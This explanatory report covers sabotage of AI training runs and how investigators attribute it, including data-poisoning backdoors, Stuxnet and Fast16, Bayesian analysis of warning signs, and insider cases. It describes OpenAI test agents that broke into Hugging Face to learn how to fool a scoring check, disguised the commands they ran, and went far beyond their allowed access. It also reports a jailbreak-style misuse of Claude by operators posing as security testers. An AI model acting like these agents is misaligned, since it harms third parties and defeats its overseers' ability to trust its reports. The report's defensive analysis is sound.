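The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make large models much harder to poison. The same pattern held for poisoned fine-tuning data, where raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

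These results are far from showing that a frontier model could be sabotaged this way. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, while the one Meta was debugging had two trillion. The experimenters put the documents straight into the training set, whereas an outsider would need the developer to collect them and not filter them out. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a second backdoor, which made a model switch languages. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted at the start would survive the safety training that normally follows, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

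According to Help Net Security, the finding makes contaminating a rival's training data a low-cost method of sabotage, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The poisoned models still worked normally without the trigger, so the study doesn't show that a few hundred documents could make a model worse in general or delay a project.

But the study does show that watching a run for faults can miss a backdoor, because nothing in the run has to look wrong. Ordinary tests can miss it too, because they are unlikely to include the trigger. To find it, a developer has to examine the data or search the finished model for hidden behaviour.

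### Stuxnet and Fast16

The best-known case of sabotage that passed for equipment failure is Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States and Israel created to damage Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, by a journalist who wrote a book on Stuxnet, says that a Dutch agent installed it in autumn 2007. It made centrifuges malfunction while operators saw readings that looked normal. Its makers chose gradual damage that engineers couldn't trace to a cause, instead of trying to destroy everything at once. They hoped to slow the programme until Iran returned to negotiations.

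Stuxnet broke centrifuges but went undetected for three years, until it accidentally spread to computers outside the enrichment plant and crashed them. Its discovery did further harm because Iranian engineers lost confidence in their computers and equipment. A developer that treated every fault as possible sabotage would do itself some of the same harm.

A less famous program, Fast16, is a closer parallel to interference with a training run, because it corrupted calculations instead of damaging machines. Its code dates from 2005, but nobody analysed it publicly until April 2026. Symantec's *Fast16* concludes that the program altered the results of simulated nuclear detonations. David Albright, a physicist who studies Iran's nuclear programme, told Zetter Zero Day that engineers would probably have blamed their own design and wasted time trying to fix it. He is confident that Iran was the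 target, though he can't exclude other countries.

The victims may have noticed that something was wrong. Symantec says an expert could have seen inconsistencies in the results. It also found that the attackers had apparently added support for an older version of the simulation software after adding support for a newer one. The victims' engineers may have gone back to the old version because the new one gave strange answers, but this is a guess. If it's right, they noticed a fault but blamed the software, and the sabotage continued.

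### How much a warning sign proves

Suppose that one fault in 1,000 is sabotage, and that a certain warning sign appears in 90% of sabotage and 2% of innocent faults. All of these numbers are invented. The sign seems strong, since sabotage is 45 times as likely to produce it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of sabotage once the sign has appeared:

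(0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.043

Suppose 100 of 100,000 faults are sabotage, and 90 of those 100 show a suspicious sign. If 1,998 of the 99,900 ordinary faults also show it, only 90 of the 2,088 faults with the sign, about 4%, are sabotage.

Suppose a second sign has the same error rates and is independent of the first. It appears in 81 of the 90 remaining cases of sabotage and in about 40 of the 1,998 remaining ordinary faults. When both signs are present, the probability of sabotage rises to 81 in 121, or about 67%.

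Two signs are independent if an innocent fault that shows the first is no more likely than any other innocent fault to show the second. Signs usually aren't independent, because one defect produces several symptoms. A faulty chip can cause a jump in the loss, a strange value in the weights and a mismatch when engineers repeat the calculation. An investigator who counted those as three separate clues would become far too confident. Similarly, Meta's 37 interruptions came from seven servers and reflected at most a handful of underlying defects.

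The last column of the table assumes that half of the innocent faults with the first sign also have the second.

| Share of faults that are sabotage (invented) | One sign | Two independent signs | Two overlapping signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 95% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 67% | 7.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 17% | 0.8% |

With overlapping signs, the middle row reaches only 7.5%. The starting share matters just as much, and it can't be estimated from the published failure figures. A credible warning that a hostile service was planning an attack would justify a higher starting share, but two teams using different starting shares could reasonably disagree about the same fault.

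Two signs of sabotage are not always independent evidence. Two alarms may depend on the same monitoring software, so that one bug sets off both. Investigators who already suspect sabotage look harder for a second sign and are more likely to find one by chance. An attacker can also make a sign less useful by imitating common faults. If imitation reduced a sign's frequency in sabotage to 2%, the same as in innocent faults, seeing it would not help the defender tell them apart.

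A 4% probability of sabotage could still justify setting aside the suspect server and preserving its records, which takes little effort. It wouldn't justify halting a run for weeks, and certainly not accusing an employee or a foreign government. The routine response has to be easy because a run with 80 faults a day would produce one or two false alarms daily from this sign alone.

### What the defender's evidence can establish

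Systems built to keep a training run going may not preserve evidence well. ByteDance's system deliberately prioritizes isolating suspect machines quickly over finding the exact cause. A Meta tool collects diagnostic data from every chip every 5 to 20 seconds but keeps it only temporarily in the servers' own memory. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases, but identifying the server doesn't explain why it failed.

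Logs kept on a separate system that the training facility's administrators can't alter fill part of this gap. They can show which account changed a setting and when, and whether someone later deleted the local record, but not whether the account's owner was the one using it. They also can't correct a reading that was false when it was recorded. Stuxnet, for example, made failing centrifuges appear normal in the instrument readings, so a protected copy of those readings would have contained the same false data.

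A developer can record a cryptographic hash of every approved data and code file. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, and it will almost certainly differ if even one character changes. Matching hashes show that the stored files are the approved ones. A mismatch shows that something changed, but the cause could be a disk error or an update that nobody recorded. Hashes don't detect files that were already bad when the developer approved them, such as a poisoned document collected from the web. They also don't prove that a machine ran the approved code correctly.

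Engineers can check the calculation itself by recomputation, which means repeating part of the run with the same data, code and starting weights and comparing the results. This works best if machines that are working correctly always give identical results. They normally don't, because chips working in parallel can add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. Meta wrote a version of its training process that removes this variation, but it runs on a single server and omits some of the usual speed optimisations.

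Repeating every computation would roughly double the computing a run needs, so researchers are looking for checks that need less. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that recomputing only the latest step after a suspicious update limited the damage. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, combined selective recomputation with other safeguards, which together added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time. Both teams worked with models of at most 1.3 billion weights, and their methods look for hardware errors. Neither result shows how well such checks would catch an attacker who knew about them.

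If recomputing a result gives a different answer, at least one of the two answers is wrong. If the error keeps occurring on the same server, a defective chip is the most likely explanation, although tampered hardware would behave the same way. A matching answer does not rule out a fault or sabotage, because an intermittent fault may not recur during the test, and bad data or altered code will produce the same bad result twice. Fast16 spread to other computers on its victims' network, so engineers who repeated a simulation on another machine got the same false answer. The test therefore needs a second machine that an intruder in the first is unlikely to have reached, with its own copy of the software.

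Checkpoints help to show when a run went wrong. Engineers can repeat the run from an early checkpoint that they trust and compare the new weights with each later checkpoint to find where they diverge. Investigators then have a few hours of logs to examine instead of several weeks. The comparison can also reveal damage that the loss curve does not show, as in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. It works only if the early checkpoint is sound, so it cannot help if the tampering began before the first checkpoint was saved. Developers may also lose the checkpoint they need if they delete old ones to save space.

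Even together, these records mostly show that something changed, and where and when. To show intent, investigators usually need to find the means, such as malicious code or an altered component. Symantec inferred the purpose of Fast16 from its selectivity, because the code interfered with simulations of high-explosive detonations but not with other uses of the same software. Accidental faults can also be selective, and one of ByteDance's silent errors affected only certain types of data. But a defective chip could not distinguish a nuclear simulation from other work, so an accident is no longer a plausible explanation for Fast16. The first clue to who wrote it came from a US National Security Agency tool leaked in 2017, which, according to Zetter Zero Day, mentioned Fast16 in a way that implied the agency or an ally had created it.

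## Finding out who carried out an attack

An investigator who has shown that an attack was deliberate, as Symantec's analysts did with Fast16, may still not know who carried it out. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides this work into three levels. Technical investigators establish how the attack worked. Operational analysts establish what kind of attack it was, including how the attacker organised it and what sort of group could have done so. At the strategic level, officials decide who was responsible, why they did it, and how serious it is. Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, not a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. They argue that "attribution is what states make of it", because the result depends heavily on how much effort a government thinks the case deserves.

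The effort put into identifying an attacker tends to increase with the damage done. Rid and Buchanan point out that a company may never investigate an intrusion that caused no obvious harm. Covert interference with a training run could escape investigation for the same reason.

### The steps of an investigation

Investigators first have to preserve the evidence, which often conflicts with repairing the damage. Engineers want to wipe a compromised machine and reuse it, but wiping destroys any traces the intruder left unless someone copies them first. After a fire or a drone strike, rescuers and repair crews can disturb the scene. At a rented training facility, the developer and the cloud company both have to save their records, and neither may know which ones will matter.

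Investigators then look for links between the attack and particular equipment, accounts or people. A link is most useful when it has few other explanations. For example, a stolen password in a suspect's files is much stronger evidence than the suspect's use of a hacking tool that anyone can download.

Capability narrows the list of suspects further, though less than it once did, because attackers can buy tools and hire people. Motive is often even weaker evidence, because several governments and companies might benefit from delaying a leading AI developer by a month. Rid and Buchanan note that a financial motive is easier to identify than a political one.

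Investigators should next compare rival explanations, including mundane ones such as an employee's mistake, and look for evidence that one explanation predicts and another doesn't. If they only collect facts that fit the suspect they favour, they can gather a lot of evidence that fits other suspects equally well.

Finally, they state how confident they are, preferably for each claim separately. An agency might have high confidence that a certain group broke in, moderate confidence that a certain state employs the group, and low confidence that the state's leaders approved the attack. Rid and Buchanan expect uncertainty to grow roughly this way as the questions move from technical to political. They also warn that mathematical models of an intrusion can appear more precise than the evidence justifies.

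Investigators don't always take these steps in order. An intelligence agency may hear about a planned attack before any machine shows signs of it, and then tell technicians where to look. A company usually has only its own logs and whatever its suppliers will share, while a government may also have informants and intercepted calls.

Later writers have been less willing to let governments set the standard of proof. The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr argued in 2020 that international law should require a state that publicly accuses another of a cyberattack to give enough evidence for others to check the accusation. Rid and Buchanan explain how a government can convince itself of who was responsible and discuss how it should communicate its findings, but a government can follow their whole procedure and still give outsiders no evidence to examine.

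### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can link to the attack | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network records | Machines, accounts and times | The machine may belong to another victim |
| Malware | Earlier attacks that used similar code | Groups share, steal and imitate code |
| Payments | The person who paid or received money | Intermediaries and false identities |
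| Drone parts | A manufacturer, and sometimes a batch | The maker may not be the user |
| Video | A place, a time and sometimes a face | Missing context, editing or fabrication |
| Intercepted messages | Orders, plans and relationships | Ambiguous language, or secrecy that keeps them out of court |

Network records are usually the first evidence in a cyber case, and they are easy to overinterpret. An attacker normally works through other people's machines, so the address in a victim's log may belong to a second victim. Investigators then need the second victim's cooperation to trace the attack further.

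Physical parts have a similar limitation. Serial numbers and components can show who built a drone and roughly when, but Iran and Russia have both used Iran's Shahed design, so the design alone would not show which of them had attacked. Launch position, radar tracks and warhead type can help to distinguish them.

Video can pinpoint a location, as it did for the Yandex site at Sasovo, but it rarely shows who ordered the attack. Intercepted messages are one of the few kinds of evidence that can, and they're more convincing when other evidence confirms them. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence over the 2014 shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. The judges relied partly on intercepted phone calls, which they could compare with phone-mast data, photographs and videos.

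### False flags

Malicious software disrupted computers at the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. It contained a hidden record of the tools used to build it, which matched a record in software by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that those tools could not have produced the code, so somebody had evidently copied the record from Lazarus. American prosecutors later accused officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, of the attack, but the officers have not stood trial.

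The possibility of forgery weakens a clue. Suppose, as an invented example, that groups A and B are equally likely suspects, and that a quirk appears in 80% of A's programs and, by coincidence, in 5% of B's. Finding the quirk raises the probability that A is responsible to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.05), or about 94%. If B deliberately copies the quirk, so that it appears in 40% of B's programs, the probability falls to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%. Because a copied quirk looks the same as a coincidental one, the investigator has to guess how often B copies it.

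Clues that an attacker can copy from a published report therefore deserve little weight. Years of payment records, or a private conversation between people who didn't expect to be overheard, are much harder to fake. A forger also has to keep every part of the story consistent, and whoever faked the Lazarus link failed. But even a false flag that a long investigation would expose may be useful if it delays a response or gives a friendly government an excuse to doubt the accusation.

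### Proxies recruited online

A state can also distance itself from an attack by hiring strangers. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. The organiser, Dylan Earl, was a young British man who had been in contact with people linked to Wagner, a Russian mercenary group, on Telegram. He pleaded guilty to aggravated arson and to an offence under Britain's National Security Act, and in October 2025 a judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison. A jury convicted three other men of the arson.

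The case against the men in London was strong, and Earl's messages gave prosecutors good evidence of whom he thought he was working for. But a Telegram account name is not enough to identify an official, and nobody from Wagner or the Russian government stood trial with him.

A Lithuanian court dealt with a similar chain in November 2025, when it convicted a Ukrainian teenager over a fire at an IKEA shop in Vilnius. He had been promised €10,000 and a used BMW. Prosecutors said that Russian military intelligence was behind the attack and had worked through intermediaries. They needed evidence about the teenager's movements to prove that he planted the device, but proving that Russia had ordered it also required evidence about people in another country whom Lithuania couldn't arrest or question.

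The uncertainty accumulates along such a chain. To take invented numbers, suppose investigators are 95% sure who recruited the arsonist. Assuming each earlier link is right, they are 80% sure which handler instructed the recruiter, 70% sure which service the handler worked for, and 60% sure that its leaders approved the attack. Multiplying these numbers gives about a 32% chance that the whole account is correct, even though each link looks reasonable by itself.

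Recruits may not know who sponsored the attack either. A man who accepts a few thousand pounds to burn a building has no reason to ask which ministry is paying, and a careful handler won't tell him. Arresting him still prevents his next attack and may deter other people from taking such jobs. It does much less to deter the sponsor, who can advertise for someone else. The state's legal responsibility depends on a separate test of how far it directed or controlled him.

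### How investigators traced the Hugging Face intrusion

The companies used ordinary methods to identify the unusual culprit behind the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous system of AI agents that had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. By then, the company had worked out how the intruder got in and which passwords it had taken, and had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know which AI model the agents used, but thought the attacker might have been misusing a commercial model or running one on the attacker's own machines.

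Hugging Face had good records, and its staff used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models refused to help because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

Some of the best evidence came from a machine outside Hugging Face that the agents had taken over and used as a base. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the intrusion. The company explained in its later technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), that it had matched these logs with those from its own platform. This let it compare what the intruder had tried to do with what had happened on its servers, and it recovered about 17,600 actions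 in all.

OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the alert that led to the attacker's identification came on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research systems. Nothing yet connected that activity with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files they had preserved from an account on an outside storage service, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them.

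Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because an attacker had taken them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible while trying to warn the victim. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the same outside storage account and the network name of one of OpenAI's internal servers.

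Any one of these links might have had another explanation. Different thieves can steal the same password, and an attacker could plant a server name to incriminate somebody. But all three together would be very hard to explain unless the companies were investigating the same intruder. OpenAI could also see in its own records that the activity came from its agents, and it announced this on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). Because the admission embarrassed OpenAI, it is stronger evidence than an accusation against a rival would be.

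OpenAI might have found out much earlier. According to its technical report, after an alert on 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to agents taking the same kind of hacking test. The staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this period among several missed opportunities. OpenAI had records that identified its agents before there was an outside victim, but the people reading them didn't recognise how serious the activity was.

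In the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and the match to OpenAI, the public evidence would have fitted a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service equally well. Schneier, a security specialist, argues that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. A government that felt pressure to name someone that weekend could easily have accused the wrong party.

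### Why the motive took longer

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI model has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Hugging Face and OpenAI both initially concluded that the agents had broken in to steal the solutions. The evidence seemed to support this, since the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets whose names suggested a connection with ExploitGym or a similar test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

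An outside investigation published five weeks later, on 26 August, gave a different explanation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

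Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had already found a way to produce the secret code that counted as proof of success, so they didn't need to steal an answer. But they believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the code, and they hoped that records of other test runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show them how to fool this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

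Under both explanations, the agents would break into Hugging Face and look for files about the test, so the logs of what they did there could not settle the question. Wijk and colleagues also had a message board that the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Either source would be valuable in an investigation of a human conspiracy.

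Reading the transcripts was slow. The first 285 or so that OpenAI supplied came from a search for signs of the intrusion. The investigators did not receive a broader set, covering most of the agents that had used the message board, until the third visit, in mid-August. Until then, they thought "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of the agents' project. It was the name of an agent, usually one that coordinated hundreds of others.

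Most transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on AI for much of the analysis. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

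The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command but had secretly run another. All the examples the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scoring system, not people. The agents could also have altered the message board, because they had gained enough access to do so by 19 July and OpenAI didn't copy it until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely but can't rule it out.

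Wijk and colleagues' account of the motive is still the best available, because it rests on thousands of messages and on reasoning that the agents made little effort to hide. It is less certain than the identification of OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period under review, which left out the later break-in to its own systems, and it could remove confidential information before publication. Wijk and colleagues say that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis, and they acknowledge that they made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

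The case only partly fits Rid and Buchanan's levels. Hugging Face understood how the attack worked before it knew who was responsible, as they would expect. But Rid and Buchanan group "who" and "why" together at the most uncertain level, and here "who" became almost certain in a day, while "why" took another 37 days. Two companies also did most of the investigating, without a government deciding what the findings meant.

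OpenAI and Hugging Face both revised their reports of the incident. OpenAI later added that its agents had used four accounts on other services. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach defends such changes when a company dates and explains them, because readers can then see what it knew at each point. An accuser who expects to make corrections would be wise to publish a confidence level with the first version.

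### Anthropic and GTG-1002

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. It said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80–90% of the work, and human operators stepped in at a few important decisions. The operators got Claude to do this by claiming that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences.

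A victim normally sees only the commands that reach its own network. The company providing the model, in this case Anthropic, can see the instructions behind those commands and the other organisations that the same accounts are attacking, so it can recognise thirty apparently separate intrusions as one campaign.

Security researchers objected that Anthropic had published almost nothing they could check. Its report contained no network addresses or samples of malicious code, which security companies often include so that others can search their own systems for signs of the same attack. The report also did not explain why Anthropic believed China was responsible. Some critics suspected the company of advertising, since the story made its model look powerful.

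These objections don't show that Anthropic was wrong. It may have had good reasons to keep its methods secret, and it said that it had shared information with the authorities and the affected organisations. But its account of how people had used Claude, which it was in an excellent position to know, deserves more trust than its claim about who employed them. It was in a much weaker position to know that, and it gave the public no evidence for it. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the victim had its own records and could confirm the match.

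### Whether AI makes attribution harder

An AI agent can remove some of the clues that have helped investigators recognise human attackers. People keep office hours, take national holidays, misspell words and reuse favourite tricks. An agent works through the night in fluent English, and thousands of customers may be using the same model. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* observes that the Hugging Face attacker's speed and independence were new, but its individual techniques were familiar. Defenders already know how to detect familiar techniques, but these are little help in identifying who is using them.

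Agents can also leave confusing code behind. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, OpenAI's agents scattered pieces of code from their test across Hugging Face's machines, and staff struggled to tell them from real malware. Staff rebuilt systems when in doubt, replacing around a third of the company's infrastructure. Nobody had intended to mislead them, but an attacker could deliberately leave similar code to make sabotage look like another test that had got out of hand.

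AI models have distinctive patterns of behavior. OpenAI's agents started their messages to each other with the same two letters, which helped investigators pick out 1.2 million relevant entries from about 20 million. Patterns like these might identify a model, or at least a group of agents working together, but they wouldn't identify the person who set the agents to work.

The provider's records are the strongest reason to think that AI could make attribution easier. They can include the attacker's instructions, the model's reasoning and the account billed for its use. Investigators of a human gang, by comparison, might wait years for one member to describe the plan. Google has used its records this way. *2026-02-13 AI创业新闻* (2026), a news digest, reproduces a report in which Google said that a North Korea-linked group had used its Gemini model to research targets.

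This advantage exists only if a provider has records and is willing to search them. An attacker who runs an open-weight or stolen model on private machines leaves no such records with anyone else. A state planning to sabotage a frontier developer would have an obvious reason to do this, and an even better reason to avoid its target's models. If Anthropic is right, GTG-1002 used an American company's model anyway, so even well-resourced attackers may accept the risk to get a better tool.

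Provider records also identify only the account, not the person behind it. If a proxy opens an account under a false name, the company will have every instruction he typed but won't know who was paying him. When the provider itself is responsible, as OpenAI was, outsiders depend on it to preserve and hand over the evidence. According to The Decoder, METR now wants AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or review the company's findings.

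## Insiders who spy or sabotage

Investigators can trace an account to a person much faster when the victim issued it to one of its own employees. An insider must be among the people who hold a password, a badge or a contract, whereas an intruder from the internet could be almost anyone. A company that logs access can often narrow that list to a handful of people.

Insiders are harder to stop than outsiders because they already have access to the site and its computer systems, may know which activities the company monitors, and spend most of the day doing what a loyal employee would do. An insider is usually more likely to succeed than an outsider and needs fewer resources, but the victim is also more likely to identify him.

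Access records can also mislead. Prosecutors say an intern used Google engineer Linwei Ding's badge to make him seem to be at the office while he was in China promoting his own company, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. A company needs a second kind of record, such as camera footage, to notice this.

### Theft and sabotage

Most of the known cases at AI companies concern theft. A thief has to get the material out, so security teams look for large transfers and unusual downloads. These checks won't detect sabotage, because a saboteur takes nothing and may only have to make a change that his job already allows.

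Intent is also easier to prove for theft than for sabotage. An engineer with his employer's chip designs on his home computer has to explain why they are there. If an engineer's code ruins a week of computation, the company may know within minutes who made the change but never find out whether it was deliberate, because he can claim that he made a mistake, and often he will be telling the truth.

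ByteDance has made one of the few public accusations that an insider sabotaged AI training. In October 2024 it said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The company denied reports that the damage exceeded $10 million, but the next month it sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. This is the employer's account, and a court might reach a different conclusion.

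In a case outside the AI industry, a US jury convicted the software developer Davis Lu in March 2025 for planting code that locked thousands of users out of his employer's network when the company removed him in 2019. A judge later sentenced him to four years in prison. His internet searches helped show that he had acted deliberately. He had a grievance about his job, and prosecutors did not suggest that any foreign government was involved.

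The shortage of public cases is weak evidence that sabotage is rare inside AI companies. Employers can quietly dismiss people they suspect, or they may mistake sabotage for a bug and never suspect anyone.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Around 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room used by executives, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

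A grand jury indicted a former OpenAI engineer on 27 October for allegedly recording conversations about OpenAI's business between about 28 September and 5 October. He faces a single charge of intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

The complaint relies heavily on records that a company keeps on its own staff. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the allegations. Cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several days, and he had used a work tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of executives. On 5 October he allegedly entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff found his unattended bag in another room, containing his identity card and a second, similar recorder. The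 recorder is harder to explain than walking past a meeting room or looking up a calendar, which many engineers do.

Prosecutors later said they found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of which captured meetings at OpenAI. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times article, puts the total at more than 160 hours and implies that all the recordings came from the recorder behind the television. That is impossible if OpenAI is right that the recorder had been there for only about two days. Prosecutors also say that he recorded meetings over three weeks in September. If so, he either placed a recorder there earlier or used another one, and nobody noticed for most of that time.

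The charge does not accuse Alfozan of espionage, stealing trade secrets, working for a foreign government or sabotage. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors have drawn attention to his Saudi contacts, including a member of the royal family who wanted him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. But their filing does not allege that this person told him to plant the recorder or take information, according to UA.News' *US prosecutors reveal OpenAI case defendant’s contacts with Saudi prince*. He did not hide all of these connections. Antena 3 reports that he hosted a round table in San Francisco that the Saudi communications minister attended.

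His first lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character". His defence has since described him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that investigators found several electronic devices at his home, which his lawyers said were for monitoring heating, water use and the cat's litter box.

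Officials have described the case more broadly than the charge does. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, announced the arrest and spoke of protecting American intellectual property from foreign threats. Prosecutors called Alfozan a danger to national security, and on 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused him bail. Tse doubted that Alfozan would lose anything by fleeing, because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay the whole bond.

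By mid-November prosecutors had told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, stolen trade secrets or work for a foreign government. On 24 November Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, half of it from Alfozan, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. Tse remarked that the case involved "no spy story" at that point, as The Times of Israel reported in *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

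At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. This doesn't quite contradict the earlier statement, because theft of a trade secret also requires an intention to benefit someone other than its owner. Prosecutors could still add charges. Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory". The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

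### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Ding's case has gone further, and it shows how hard it can be to prove that an insider was helping a state. He joined Google in 2019 and, from May 2022 to May 2023, copied confidential files to a personal cloud account. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large AI models. The first indictment covered more than 500 files, a later one more than 1,000, and prosecutors showed the jury over 2,000 pages, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. While still at Google, he received an offer to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan.

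According to the indictment, Google discovered the uploads only after it learned in December 2023 that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Staff then searched his network history and found records of uploads dating back about 19 months. The logs were good enough to identify him but had not led to an earlier investigation.

In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets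 partially overturned* (2026).

Chhabria ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Some of the strongest evidence of a link to the state, such as his application to a government-backed talent programme, dated from late 2023. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

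Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions don't require proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the government could penalise his business network even after the espionage charges failed.

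A prison sentence of less than a year may not deter someone who hopes to build a company on the stolen designs. Losing a career at Google might deter him more, but not if he already planned to leave.

### What each control prevents, and what it costs

Vetting checks a person's identity, history and outside interests. It can catch an applicant with an undisclosed employer or a false name, the risk that Anthropic mentioned to investors. It is much less useful against someone who changes after joining. Ding had been at Google for about three years before he began copying files. In a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint, Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting risky insiders, criticizes employers that verify people once and then trust them. Repeating the checks would help, but it intrudes on employees' private lives. Vetting also slows hiring and tends to exclude good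 candidates whose records are abroad and hard to confirm.

Least privilege means giving employees only the access their current jobs require. This limits what they can copy or break if they turn hostile. It also slows researchers down and may lose them ideas, because they often learn from code and results outside their own projects. AI tools that search internal documents make the rule harder to apply, since one answer can draw on many files. A company would have to limit the tool to files that the person asking is allowed to see.

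Requiring two people to approve sensitive changes prevents anyone from making one alone. A hostile insider has to recruit or deceive a colleague, and the second person also catches honest mistakes. If a reviewer had spent ten minutes on each of the 9,582 deliberate restarts that ByteDance's engineers counted in three months, the reviews would have taken about 1,600 hours, or roughly three people working full time. A frontier developer can easily afford that. Delays are probably a bigger problem, especially at night, when a large cluster sits idle waiting for approval. Tired reviewers may also start approving everything.

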